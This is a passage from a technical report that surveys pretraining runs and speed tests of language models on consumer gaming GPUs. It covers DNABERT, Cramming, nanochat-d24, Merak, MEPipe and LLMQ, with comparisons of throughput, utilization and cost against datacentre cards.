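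The choice makes the run a weaker guide to training large models than you would expect from its total FLOP. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 12B model has a training state of about 190 GB, compared with 32 GB for Puro-2B. Its gradients are six times as large, so every all-reduce would take longer. According to the limitations appendix, a larger model or cluster would need a new design for memory and communication, perhaps with a smaller vocabulary or a different way of splitting the output layer, and the card's memory could become the bottleneck. Luo and colleagues' cost curve covers smaller budgets for the same 2B model, and they make no claim about how costs would grow with model size.

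## Smaller completed runs by academics and individuals

Academics and hobbyists pretrained models on gaming cards for years before Puro-2B, usually on a single machine with eight cards or fewer. Nobody keeps a register of these runs, so their total number is unknown. Six well-documented runs range from a one-day experiment on a single card to a genome model trained on eight cards for most of a month.

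### Genome models on eight RTX 2080 Ti cards

A genome is a long string of four letters, so the methods used to train models on text also work on DNA. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pretrained DNABERT on the human genome in about 25 days, using eight RTX 2080 Tis, gaming cards released in 2018 with 11 GB of memory each. They said they published the weights and code because pretraining is expensive.

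DNABERT follows the design of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018. Models of this type fill in missing tokens rather than write text. During training, the software hides some of the tokens, typically 15 percent, and the model learns to predict them from the context on both sides. Researchers then fine-tune it to classify passages or, in DNABERT's case, to recognise functional parts of a genome. Training takes about the same compute per token as it does for other language models, so the 6ND rule still applies.

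Two years later, much of the same team trained a better model on the same kind of cards in 14 days. *DNABERT-2* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used the genomes of 135 species and a new way of splitting DNA into tokens. DNABERT had moved a short window along the genome one letter at a time, so it produced almost as many tokens as there were letters. DNABERT-2 merges common strings into longer tokens, which makes the sequences about five times shorter. It averaged 66.8 on 28 tests, while the best DNABERT variant averaged 61.6.

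The Nucleotide Transformer, a genome model with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 66.9 on the same tests after training for 28 days on 128 A100s, 32 times as many GPU-days as DNABERT-2 took. Zhou and colleagues give the ratio as 92, apparently because they also account for the A100's higher speed. As with Puro-2B, most of the difference came from DNABERT-2 needing less computation, because it has about a twentieth as many parameters.

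### A BERT-type text model in one day

Geiping and Goldstein (2022), in *Cramming*, tested how good a language model one person could train on one GPU in 24 hours. They trained from random weights without help from existing models, and the 24 hours excluded data preparation. On a single RTX 2080 Ti, their best recipe scored 78.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 80.9 for the original BERT-base.

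Google had trained BERT for four days on 16 of its own TPU chips. Those chips could have done at most 6.8×10²⁰ FLOP in that time, about 136 times the gaming card's one-day maximum of 5×10¹⁸ FLOP.

The training recipe mattered a great deal. When Geiping and Goldstein stopped BERT's original recipe after one day on the same card, the model scored 52.0, not far above the 45.5 of a model with no pretraining. The many redesigned versions they tried all ended the day with about the same error. Smaller models processed more text but learned less from each token, and the two effects cancelled out. They gained more by removing operations that took time but added few parameters, raising and lowering the learning rate more sharply, filtering the text, and putting sequences of common tokens first.

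The one-day model did worst at judging whether sentences are grammatical, scoring 47.2 to BERT's 56.5. Extra computation closed the overall gap slowly. The same recipe reached at most 80.6 on eight workstation cards over two days, with about 40 times as much computation available.

Geiping and Goldstein also list an earlier run on similar hardware. In 2020, the developers of SqueezeBERT, a faster variant of BERT, trained it for four days on eight Titan RTX cards, which NVIDIA sold to consumers outside the GeForce line.

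### Chatbot-style models on a single card

Individuals have since trained small models that generate text one token at a time, like those behind chatbots. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) describes training one at home on an RTX 3090, which Thomas had expected to take too long based on earlier estimates. The model has 163 million parameters, similar in scale to the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and took 48 hours to train. Judging by his logs, it was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

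He then rented datacentre GPUs to test improvements faster. Eight A100s did the same training in under four hours for about $35 (Thomas, 2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 29*), which makes each A100 at least 1.5 times as fast as the RTX 3090. The A100's rated speed is 4.4 times the RTX 3090's, so his code probably left much of that speed unused. By April 2026 he had a model almost as good as GPT-2 small, trained at home in 44 hours (Thomas, 2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32m*).

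In March 2026, the Hugging Face user Nekochu released *nanochat-d24*, a larger model trained on a single card, an RTX 5090. The training used an adapted version of nanochat, a compact training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Pretraining took about 3.8 days, followed by half a day of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

The model has 1.38 billion parameters, but about 604 million of them are in lookup tables, which need almost no computation. The other 0.78 billion account for nearly all of it. Training ran for 29,232 steps, each on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That makes 7.7 billion tokens, or about 10 for each parameter outside the lookup tables.

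Its test scores are low. A late pretraining checkpoint scored 23.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Fine-tuning raised that to 35.3 percent. The final model solved 16.5 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fine-tuning data repeated MMLU material three times and GSM8K material four times, so part of the improvement probably comes from practice on the same type of question.

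### The runs compared

| Model | Year | Cards | Days | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT | 2021 | 8 RTX 2080 Ti | 25 | 86–89M | 122B | 6×10¹⁹ | Up to 61.6 on 28 DNA tests |
| One-day BERT | 2022 | 1 RTX 2080 Ti | 1 | about 110M | – | under 5×10¹⁸ | GLUE 78.3 (BERT-base: 80.9) |
| DNABERT-2 | 2023 | 8 RTX 2080 Ti | 14 | 117M | 262B | 1.8×10²⁰ | 66.8 on the same DNA tests |
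| Schultheis and Alistarh's model | 2025 | 4 RTX 4090 | about 5 | 1.5B | 30B | 2.7×10²⁰ | Finished base model |
| Thomas's first model | 2025 | 1 RTX 3090 | 2 | 163M | 3.3B | 3×10¹⁸ | Below GPT-2 small |
| nanochat-d24 | 2026 | 1 RTX 5090 | 3.8 | 1.38B (0.78B in computation) | 7.7B | 3.6×10¹⁹ | MMLU 35% after fine-tuning |

The six runs together used about 3 percent as much computation as Puro-2B. Each used at most eight cards, which fit in one server, so the runs provide no evidence about training across a network.

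Dividing the FLOP by the time and the number of cards gives the average speed per card. DNABERT's cards averaged about 4 TFLOP/s each, compared with 19 for DNABERT-2 on the same type of card. Thomas's RTX 3090 averaged 18 TFLOP/s, a quarter of its BF16 peak. The RTX 5090 that trained nanochat-d24 averaged about 109 TFLOP/s, less than half the speed each Puro-2B card sustained in Phase 1.

From DNABERT to nanochat-d24, speed per card rose about thirtyfold, while the cards' rated 16-bit speed rose only about fourfold. Most of the improvement must have come from better software and lower-precision number formats, so early runs are a poor guide to what the hardware could do.

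### What hardware academics have

University researchers normally work with eight GPUs or fewer. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. The RTX 3090, the A6000 workstation card and the A100 were among the most common models. One professor's college had no computing cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s.

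Forty-one percent of respondents said their cluster did not support jobs on more than one server, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud GPUs. Only 17 percent had run pretraining experiments, all on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Respondents heard about the survey through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

Much academic work done on gaming cards involves small, specialised models. For example, *Unifying Continuous and Discrete Text Diffusion with Non-simultaneous Diffusion Processes* (2025) reports training an English–German translation model on four RTX 3090s in nearly four days.

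### How long standard models would take

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to reproduce well-known models on this hardware, without training any of them to completion. For each combination of model and GPUs, they tried up to 22 ways of saving memory, timed three forward and backward passes and three weight updates on random data, and scaled those times up to the full run.

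Khandelwal and colleagues' main examples were the Pythia models, a family of open language models trained on 300 billion tokens each. The table gives their estimates of training time on eight GPUs. The utilization column divides their count of each model's total FLOP by the number eight RTX 3090s could perform at peak speed in the estimated time.

| Pythia model | Eight RTX 3090s | Implied RTX 3090 utilization | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
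|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 19 days | 88% | 6 days | 3 days |
| 1B | 30 days | 129% | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8B | 177 days | 62% | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9B | 1,250 days | 21% | 77 days | 32 days |

The 1B estimate cannot be right, because no card can run at 129 percent of its peak for a month. The paper's title has the same problem, since it contrasts training Pythia-1B on four H100s, which cost over $100,000, with training it on two RTX 3090s in about 108 days. Using the same FLOP count and peak speed, two RTX 3090s would need at least 155 days, or about 310 at a more realistic 50 percent utilization. The error may come from timing so few steps, and the RTX 3090 times for the smaller models are probably too optimistic in general.

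The estimates for larger models are more plausible, and they show gaming cards falling further behind as models grow. An A100 is rated at 4.4 times the speed of an RTX 3090. Eight A100s would train the 2.8B model 5 times as fast as eight RTX 3090s, and the 6.9B model 16 times as fast. Eight RTX 3090s can hold the larger model's training state, about 110 GB, only with sharding or offloading, and both methods send a lot of data over the slow PCIe links.

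This also reverses the RTX 3090s' cost advantage. At the prices Khandelwal and colleagues used, a server with eight second-hand RTX 3090s cost about $21,000, one with eight A100s $163,000 and one with eight H100s $251,000. If those prices are spread over five years of constant use, the hardware cost of training the 2.8B model would be about $2,000 on RTX 3090s, $3,100 on A100s and $2,100 on H100s. For the 6.9B model it would be $14,400, $6,900 and $4,400. These figures exclude electricity.

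The 6.9B result depended on the software available in 2024 as well as the cards. Khandelwal and colleagues used standard libraries and left out pipeline parallelism because it needs extensive work for each model. Schultheis and Alistarh later measured 2,700 tokens per second for a 7B model on a single RTX 4090. At that speed, the card would process 300 billion tokens in about 1,290 days, nearly as fast as the eight RTX 3090s.

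Gaming GPUs are less of a handicap for image models because these models need less memory. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training ConvNeXt, an image-recognition model with 390 million parameters, would take 27 days on eight RTX 3090s and 8 days on eight A100s.

### Reporting bias

People rarely write up training runs that crashed, diverged or ran out of money. One exception appears in the notes to nanochat-d24, whose reinforcement learning collapsed after step 400 until Nekochu changed the learning-rate schedule. Nobody knows how many attempts on gaming cards fail, so the finished runs probably make the cards look more dependable than they are.

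Published papers also often omit the hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only half named a GPU model, and 38.5 percent gave both the model and the number of cards. Reporting has improved, and 49 percent of the 2025 papers gave both. But the model and number of cards show only how fast the hardware could run, so calculating utilization also requires the training time and the amount of computation.

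When papers give a number of GPUs, it is often too low. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, asked authors how many GPUs they had used and compared the answers with the numbers in 140 of their papers. The authors' number was higher than the published one in 46 percent of cases and lower in 15 percent. Some authors explained that they had run extra experiments left out of the paper. A paper can therefore describe its final training run accurately and still understate the computing the project needed.

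A different bias makes gaming cards look less capable than they are, because groups that can get datacentre GPUs generally use those instead. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 50 percent more respondents had access to datacentre GPUs than to gaming or workstation cards. Chen and colleagues found that A100-class GPUs have been the most common type in language-processing papers since 2023. Genome researchers show the same preference. *Toward Understanding BERT-Like Pre-Training for DNA Foundation Models* (2023) trained its own version of DNABERT-2 on eight A100s, in about 7 days instead of 14.

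The people with the most money and engineering skill have therefore had little reason to push gaming cards to their limits, which is partly why most published runs are small. Luo and colleagues explain that the team behind Puro-2B, the largest run, could not get the newest datacentre chips. A state cut off from those chips would have the same reason to use gaming cards and far more money.

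## Speed tests on clusters of several gaming-GPU servers

Training a model too large for one server requires sending data over a network as well as over PCIe. Apart from the Puro-2B run, most of the evidence on how gaming cards perform in this setup comes from speed tests. Chinese universities led all five tests described here, which used 16 to 64 cards.

### Merak on 64 RTX 3090s

*Merak* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports training speeds on 16 servers with four RTX 3090s each at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese military. The cards in a server communicated over PCIe 3.0, which carries about 16 GB/s in each direction, half as much as PCIe 4.0. The servers communicated over 100 Gbps (12.5 GB/s) InfiniBand.

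The models were GPT-type, with 1.4, 2.5, 8.3 and 20 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 20B model's training state takes up 320 GB. Sixteen RTX 3090s have 384 GB in total, but activations also need memory, and no software in the test could run the 20B model on 16 cards. The results for that model therefore come from runs on 32 and 64 cards.

Merak is a program that combines data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. Part of its advantage comes from a pipeline schedule with less idle time. Large models usually train with recomputation, in which each card discards most activations after the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. If the forward pass through one stage takes one unit of time, recomputation takes another and the backward pass takes two. With s stages and m microbatches, each card works for 4m units and, under the usual schedule, is idle for 4(s − 1)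 units.

Recomputation needs only data that the card already holds, so Merak does it while the card waits for gradients from the next stage. It also skips recomputation in the last stage, where the backward pass starts right after the forward pass. That reduces the waiting to 3(s − 2) units. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, each card waits 18 units instead of 28, on top of 128 units of work. When Lai and colleagues used twice as many microbatches as stages, the schedule shortened each step by 19 to 22 percent, while the formula predicts only 9 to 14 percent. They attribute the rest to a more even load, because skipping recomputation in the last stage leaves time for the output layer, which also runs there.

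Merak also recomputes fewer activations. Recomputation adds about a third to the arithmetic, and the other programs could only switch it on or off for the whole model. Early pipeline stages hold activations for more microbatches at once than late stages do, so the late stages have unused memory. Merak keeps as many activations on each card as will fit. For the 2.5B model on eight cards in an eight-stage pipeline, this raised memory use from 9 to 22 GB and speed from 6.39 to 7.72 sequences per second. That was 13 percent faster than the best ordinary setting, which used four stages and reached 6.84.

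For tensor parallelism, Merak splits each microbatch in two so that the cards can exchange results for one half while computing the other. If a layer's forward computation takes one unit of time, its backward computation takes two, and communication takes one in each pass, the two passes together take five units without overlap and about three with it. In practice, the overlap made tensor parallelism 1.46 to 1.57 times as fast.

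Lai and colleagues compared the whole Merak system with DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and PaddlePaddle, three widely used training programs, after searching for each program's best settings. Merak was 1.18 to 1.61 times as fast as the best of them, with the largest gain on the 20B model. Going from 32 to 64 cards reduced the 20B model's speed per card by only 3.3 percent. Puro-2B lost 19 percent between 24 and 96 cards, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Lai and colleagues doubled the batch along with the cards, so each card had as much work between gradient exchanges as before. Even so, the 1.4B model slowed down noticeably as they added servers, because it has less arithmetic to do for each exchange.

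A speed-up over other software reveals little about how well the cards themselves ran. Lai and colleagues show the 20B speeds only in a chart, but the 2.5B test allows a calculation. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, so 7.72 sequences per second is 7,900 tokens per second:

6 × 2.5×10⁹ × 7,900 / 8 cards ≈ 14.8 TFLOP/s per card

That is 21 percent of the RTX 3090's 16-bit peak of 71 TFLOP/s, and slightly less than the 18 TFLOP/s Thomas got from a single RTX 3090 at home. The measurement comes from a test of selective recomputation on two servers, so the complete system may have been somewhat faster, but the cluster probably still used less than half of its rated speed.

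### Tensor parallelism over PCIe

Training the 8.3B and 20B models with Merak required tensor parallelism, unlike the Puro-2B run. Two other tests measured how much the extra communication from tensor parallelism slows training on cards without fast links.

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Galvatron*, trained a BERT-type model with 672 million parameters on Titan RTX cards, first on eight in one server and then on 16 in two. The links were PCIe 3.0 and 100 Gbps InfiniBand, as in the Merak cluster. They limited each card to 16 GB of memory and recorded the best speed for each way of dividing the work:

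| Sequences per second | 8 cards | 16 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism only | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Data parallelism only | 6.4 | 12.1 |
| Pipeline parallelism only | 13.0 | 23.3 |
| Full sharding | 12.5 | 30.4 |
| Best mixture found by Galvatron | 15.1 | 32.7 |

With tensor parallelism alone, the second server added almost no speed. This is a worst case, since engineers normally keep tensor parallelism within small groups of cards. Some of the best combinations of methods for eight cards used it this way. Miao and colleagues recommend pipeline parallelism for the slowest links.

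In a later NUDT paper, *Automated Tensor Model Parallelism with Overlapped Communication for Efficient Foundation Model Training* (2023), Li, Lai and colleagues found that communication took 59 and 65 percent of the training time for two models that they split across four RTX 3090s with Megatron-LM. Their program, Oases, extends Merak's method of computing one half of a batch while communicating the other. It continues the overlap from recomputation into the backward pass, skips an exchange whose result the backward pass doesn't need, and can split different layers across different numbers of cards.

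They ran it on 32 RTX 3090s in eight servers, with and without NVLink bridges. A bridge joins only two cards, so each four-card server had two separate pairs. The table gives total speed in thousands of tokens per second:

| Model width | Megatron-LM, PCIe | Megatron-LM, NVLink | Oases, PCIe | Oases, NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 23.0 | 31.4 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| 4,096 | 14.0 | 18.1 | 24.3 | 25.2 |
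| 8,192 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

NVLink made Megatron-LM 37 percent faster on the narrowest of these models, compared with the 10 percent that Zhang and colleagues measured with data parallelism and sharding. With Oases the gain was 14 percent, and on the wider models it nearly disappeared. The widest model needed tensor parallelism across eight cards, so its traffic had to leave the server, and a bridge between two cards could do little to speed up training.

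Better software can therefore make up for much of the speed lost without an NVLink bridge. This doesn't show that these cards could match a datacentre server, where NVLink joins all eight GPUs at several times the speed of a bridge. Li and colleagues also report that the cards' processors were active 62 to 96 percent of the time with Oases on PCIe. This measure differs from MFU because a processor can be active and still work far below its peak.

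### Gradient exchange on two 16-card clusters

With data parallelism, GPUs exchange gradients over the network, and an ordinary all-reduce sends all of them, even though sometimes most are zeros. A batch of text uses only some of the tokens in the vocabulary, so the other tokens' rows in the input embedding get no gradient.

*EmbRace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the embedding among the cards by columns and sends only the rows in use, starting with those needed for the next batch. The researchers tested it at NUDT on 16 RTX 3090s and on 16 RTX 2080s, which are older cards with 8 GB of memory each. Each cluster had four cards per server and 100 Gbps InfiniBand. EmbRace was 1.02 to 1.77 times as fast as the fastest existing method on the RTX 3090s, and 1.09 to 2.41 times as fast on the RTX 2080s.

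The largest gains came from a model whose parameters are 97 percent embeddings. BERT-base, whose parameters are 21 percent embeddings, gained only 2 to 6 percent on RTX 3090s. In Puro-2B the input embedding is about 15 percent of the model, so a current language model would probably gain little.

With four times as many RTX 3090s, BERT-base trained 3.94 times as fast, which is close to ideal, but a translation model trained only 2.53 times as fast. All four models tested had well under a billion parameters. Even for models this small, the speedup from adding GPUs over a network depends heavily on the model.

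### MEPipe on 64 RTX 4090s

The best results on a network of RTX 4090s come from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MEPipe*. They used eight servers at Tsinghua University, each with eight cards. PCIe 4.0 connected the cards inside each server, and 100 Gbps InfiniBand connected the servers. They tested Llama 2 designs with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, removing two layers from each to balance the pipeline.

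MEPipe avoids tensor parallelism because the cards lack NVLink. Instead, it cuts each sequence of 4,096 tokens into slices and sends them through the pipeline one after another. A token in these models depends only on earlier tokens, so the first slice can move on to the next card while the second is still being processed. Cards spend less time idle and can begin the backward pass sooner, which frees memory. Using four slices per sequence reduces activation memory by more than 70 percent compared with the standard schedule. However, GPUs process small slices less efficiently, and going from one slice to eight slowed each layer of the 13B model by 12.6 percent.

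Sun and colleagues report 116 TFLOP/s per card for the 13B model and an MFU of 35 percent. The MFU is misleadingly low because it is calculated against 330 TFLOP/s, the RTX 4090's peak with 16-bit sums. The team used 32-bit sums, and the MFU is 70 percent when calculated against the 165 TFLOP/s peak for those.

The 116 TFLOP/s is slightly too high for comparison with Puro-2B, however. It matches a count in which every token attends to the whole sequence, while the count used above for Puro-2B includes only attention to earlier tokens. The table applies the Puro-2B method to all three models:

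| Model | Seconds per step | TFLOP/s per card, as reported | TFLOP/s per card, Puro-2B method | MFU at 165 TFLOP/s peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.17 | 112 | 104 | 63% |
| 13B | 5.85 | 116 | 109 | 66% |
| 34B | 17.04 | 102 | 97 | 59% |

These are strong results for cards with slow links. Schultheis and Alistarh got 71 percent for a 7B model on a single RTX 4090, so spreading the work over eight servers reduced efficiency surprisingly little. None of these five tests used RTX 5090s, but Luo and colleagues report a precision-weighted MFU of about 73 percent for the first phase of the Puro-2B run, on 24 of those cards.

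The team also tested 32 A100s in four servers and got almost the same speeds, so each A100 was about as fast as two RTX 4090s. An eight-card server cost $30,000 with RTX 4090s and $150,000 with A100s, so the gaming cluster cost $240,000 and the A100 cluster $600,000. On that basis, the team claims that RTX 4090s are 2.5 times as cost-effective. At full power, the gaming cards draw a total of 28.8 kW and the A100s 12.8 kW. Sun and colleagues calculate that the A100s would take about 24 years to recover their higher price through lower electricity bills.

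They also imitated much larger clusters by shrinking the batch. Llama 2 trained on 1,024 sequences per step. If 2,048 cards shared a batch of that size, each group of 64 would get 32 sequences, so they timed their 64 cards on 32. For the 13B model, the best competing method took 3.20 seconds per step, and MEPipe was 1.68 times as fast, or about 1.9 seconds. The speed per card was 23 percent lower with 32 sequences than with 128.

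The pipeline formula explains this loss. The team ran eight pipelines of eight cards and cut each sequence into four slices. With 128 sequences per step, each pipeline gets 64 slices and is idle 7/71, or 10 percent, of the time. With 32 sequences, it gets 16 slices and is idle 7/23, or 30 percent, of the time, which by itself would make each card 23 percent slower. The test imitated 2,048 cards only by using the smaller batch, so it did not measure the effect of sending gradients between hundreds of servers, as a real cluster of that size would have to do.

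### Time to train a 20B model

A 20B model trained on 400 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, takes 6 × 2×10¹⁰ × 4×10¹¹ = 4.8×10²² FLOP, about three times as much as Puro-2B. The time this would take on 64 cards depends mainly on the speed assumed:

| 64 cards of this type | TFLOP/s per card | Days |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, at Merak's speed for the 2.5B model | 14.8 | 587 |
| RTX 3090, at half its peak | 35.5 | 244 |
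| RTX 3090, at its full peak | 71 | 122 |
| RTX 4090, at MEPipe's speed for the 34B model | 97 | 90 |

The first row is the best estimate for the NUDT cluster as it ran in 2022, though it applies the speed of a 2.5B model to a 20B model. The larger model needs tensor parallelism, which would slow training, but its wider layers use the cards more efficiently. Even at their full rated speed, which no real run reaches, the RTX 3090s would need four months. The RTX 4090s would take about three months, which is feasible for a group willing to wait.

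### What a few hundred steps leave out

These estimates all assume that a speed measured over minutes would last for months. Lai and colleagues averaged speed over 100 steps, as did Miao and colleagues. The Oases test used the last 20 of 100 steps, MEPipe used the last 10 of 100, and EmbRace used 500 steps. Training MEPipe's 13B model for 100 steps takes about ten minutes. At the same speed and batch size, pretraining it on 260 billion tokens would take 34 days and about 500,000 steps.

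None of the tests produced a useful large model. The EmbRace team trained two small models on eight RTX 3090s until they matched the quality reached with standard software, which showed that its changes to the gradient exchange did no harm. The case for Merak and MEPipe is theoretical. Both change the order of the calculations but not the result, so learning should proceed as usual. This is a good argument about the scheduling, but it doesn't cover the number format. Sun and colleagues warn that the 16-bit format they used is prone to numbers too large or too small for it to represent. BF16 covers a wider range and runs at the same speed on an RTX 4090, so a real run could probably avoid the problem by using it.

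Hardware failures are a more serious concern, because a pipeline stops when any of its cards fails, and the other copies of the model then have to wait at the next gradient exchange. Sun and colleagues use the log of a Meta training run in which a cluster of about a thousand A100s failed roughly every 12 hours. Since recent software can recover in minutes, they estimate that a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5 percent of its time to failures. At the same failure rate per card, a 64-card cluster would stop roughly every eight days, or about 75 times in a 587-day run.

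That would be tolerable, but that failure rate is for datacentre GPUs. Gaming cards running at full power for months in crowded servers may fail more often, and tests lasting a few minutes are too short to show whether they do. Puro-2B's 17.6 days of training are better evidence, though they cover only one cluster and a small model.

### Open research at a military university

Three of the five tests come from NUDT, but the published record doesn't support treating them as signs of a military AI programme built on gaming cards. The researchers signed their papers, described the hardware and tested on public datasets. The Merak paper credits two Chinese state research funds, and anyone can download the program from the group's GitHub page, HPDL-Group's *Merak*.

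The cluster was also small. Its 64 RTX 3090s have less combined peak 16-bit throughput than five H100s, and Tsinghua's 64 RTX 4090s have about as much as 11. NUDT did gain experience in running large models over slow links, and it shared much of that experience by publishing its methods.

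## Speed tests on one machine: fitting larger models by offloading

Researchers can fit a larger model without adding servers by offloading, which moves part of the training state to the computer's main memory and copies it to the GPU when needed. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of main memory at roughly $5 to $12 per gigabyte, compared with about $20 for the memory on datacentre GPUs. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) traces the method to ZeRO-Offload, which moved gradients and optimizer values to main memory, and ZeRO-Infinity, which extended offloading to solid-state drives.

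Offloading lets a card train much larger models. In the *Quartet II* speed test, a 32 GB RTX 5090 could hold at most a 1.1B model. With offloading, Schultheis and Alistarh ran a 7B model on a cheaper 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti.

### How many tokens it takes to hide a transfer

Offloading costs little speed if the card can fetch one layer's weights while it computes the previous layer. Suppose a layer has P parameters in BF16, or 2P bytes. Over PCIe 4.0, at 32 GB/s, fetching them takes 2P / (32×10⁹) seconds. The forward pass on T tokens needs 2PT operations, which take an RTX 4090 at least 2PT / (165×10¹²) seconds. The two times are equal when

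T = 165×10¹² / 32×10⁹ ≈ 5,200 tokens

The size of the layer cancels out, so a larger model does not need more tokens per fetch. FP8 needs the same number of tokens because it halves the data transferred and doubles the arithmetic speed. The card only needs enough free memory for the activations of about 5,200 tokens, or fewer if it computes below its peak speed.

Slower cards need fewer tokens per batch to hide a transfer behind computation. An H100 on PCIe 5.0 would need about 15,000 tokens to hide the same transfer. Schultheis and Alistarh saw this effect among gaming cards. On the 7B model, the RTX 5060 Ti reached 70 percent MFU and the RTX 4090 reached 61 percent. The 5060 Ti has about a third of the 4090's arithmetic speed but the same PCIe bandwidth.

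### Offloading in 2023

Early tests of offloading on gaming cards gave poor results. Zhang and colleagues tried it on eight-GPU servers, using sequences of only 350 tokens. With one sequence per card and both weights and optimizer values in main memory, eight RTX 4090s trained a 7B model at 64 tokens per second. Each card processed 350 tokens per fetch from main memory, far fewer than the 5,200 needed to hide the fetch time behind computation.

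Larger batches with recomputation made the 7B model about 55 times as fast on these cards, but the 13B model only about 8 times. The table shows the highest speed for each server, in tokens per second, leaving out tests with 4-bit quantization:

| Model | Eight RTX 4090s | Eight A800s | A800 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3,595 | 27,937 | 8 times |
| 13B | 173 | 14,863 | 86 times |

In the 13B test, with 32 sequences per card, a step covered about 90,000 tokens and took more than eight minutes. The arithmetic would have taken about 5 seconds at peak speed, and fetching the weights three times over PCIe would have taken less than 3 seconds. The rest of the delay must have come from the software or a part of the server other than PCIe. Zhang and colleagues concluded that servers with fast links and large GPU memory were better suited to full pretraining, which was reasonable given the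 software they tested.

### One training step in LLMQ

LLMQ, the program by Schultheis and Alistarh, combines offloading with several other ways of saving memory. Its test of a 14B model on four RTX 4090s used nearly all of these methods.

LLMQ first shrinks the training state. It keeps the master weights, gradients and both AdamW averages in 16 bits, and adds an FP8 copy of the weights for the matrix multiplications. That makes 9 bytes per parameter instead of 16, or 126 GB for a 14B model. Small updates would normally be lost to rounding in 16-bit numbers, so it rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The four cards have 96 GB between them, so the state still doesn't fit. The gradients stay on the cards, at about 7 GB each, and everything else goes to main memory.

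**Forward pass.** Each of the four cards converts its quarter of the ordinary layers' weights to FP8 and writes them to main memory. All four cards then read each layer from there as they need it. With ordinary sharding, each card would fetch the missing weights from the other cards, but NVIDIA's driver sends those transfers through main memory anyway, so each one requires a write and then a read. Because the FP8 copy stays in main memory, later microbatches and the backward pass need only the read.

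To save more memory, each card keeps only one set of activations per layer, the running sum passed from layer to layer, and moves that to main memory too. The output layer scores about 152,000 possible tokens at every position, so the program processes that layer's input in small chunks.

In the backward pass, each card works from the last layer to the first. It fetches the weights and saved activations, recomputes the activations that weren't saved, and calculates the gradients, which the cards then add together. NVIDIA's standard communication library uses the GPU's processors for this step. LLMQ instead moves the data with the GPU's copy engines, separate circuits that only transfer data, while the processors continue with the next layer. The processors do the addition once the copies arrive.

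**Optimizer update.** LLMQ repeats both passes until it has covered about 500,000 tokens, which takes 64 seconds. Each card then updates its quarter of the model, reading 21 GB of master weights and averages from main memory and writing the new values back. This takes at least 0.7 seconds in each direction, which is slow for an optimizer, but it adds only a few percent to the step time because it happens once per step.

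Using the copy engines raised the 14B model's speed from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. Using them only to fetch weights raised it to 6,300. The copy engines made little difference on four L40S cards, which are professional GPUs that allow direct transfers.

LLMQ divides the work between FP8 and BF16 much as the Puro-2B run did. That run stayed stable over 1.4 trillion tokens, although Luo and colleagues used finer scaling.

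### LLMQ's speed compared with professional cards

The table gives FP8 training speed in tokens per second, with MFU in brackets:

| Model | One RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20,000 (69%) | 71,000 (60%) | 81,000 (31%) |
| 3B | 10,600 (68%) | 38,000 (61%) | 45,000 (32%) |
| 7B | 4,300 (61%) | 16,500 (58%) | 21,000 (34%) |
| 14B | 2,000 (55%) | 7,800 (54%) | 10,000 (31%) |
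| 32B | – | 3,400 (51%) | 4,200 (29%) |

MFU falls only slowly as the model grows, which is consistent with the transfer calculation. In BF16, LLMQ trained the 14B model at 5,200 tokens per second on four RTX 4090s, 30 times the speed that Zhang and colleagues got in 2023 for a 13B model on eight. LLMQ was also twice as fast as LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning program, which ran out of memory on the 32B model.

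The L40S cards ran well below their rated speed, which makes the gaming cards look better by comparison. An L40S is rated at 362 TFLOP/s in BF16, more than twice the RTX 4090's speed, yet four of them trained the 32B model only 24 percent faster. Schultheis and Alistarh suspect that the L40S cards slowed down to limit heat or power use, because even a single large matrix multiplication reached only 270 TFLOP/s. But calculating MFU against 270 TFLOP/s would raise the 32B figure only from 29 to about 39 percent, so a slowdown of that size explains only part of the gap.

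An H100 is a better comparison. LLM.Q's download page on PyPI lists 18,000 tokens per second for a 7B model on one H100, slightly more than four RTX 4090s process. The four cards cost about a quarter as much as the H100. However, the H100 reached only 42 percent of its theoretical limit in this test, and software written for datacentre GPUs might use it better.

The same page lists 3,900 tokens per second for a 14B model in BF16 on four RTX 5090s, less than the 5,100 on four older RTX 4090s. The RTX 5090s were probably slower because their test used much smaller microbatches and did not switch on the copy-engine transfers. According to the page, speeds also vary with cooling and power supply, especially outside datacentres.

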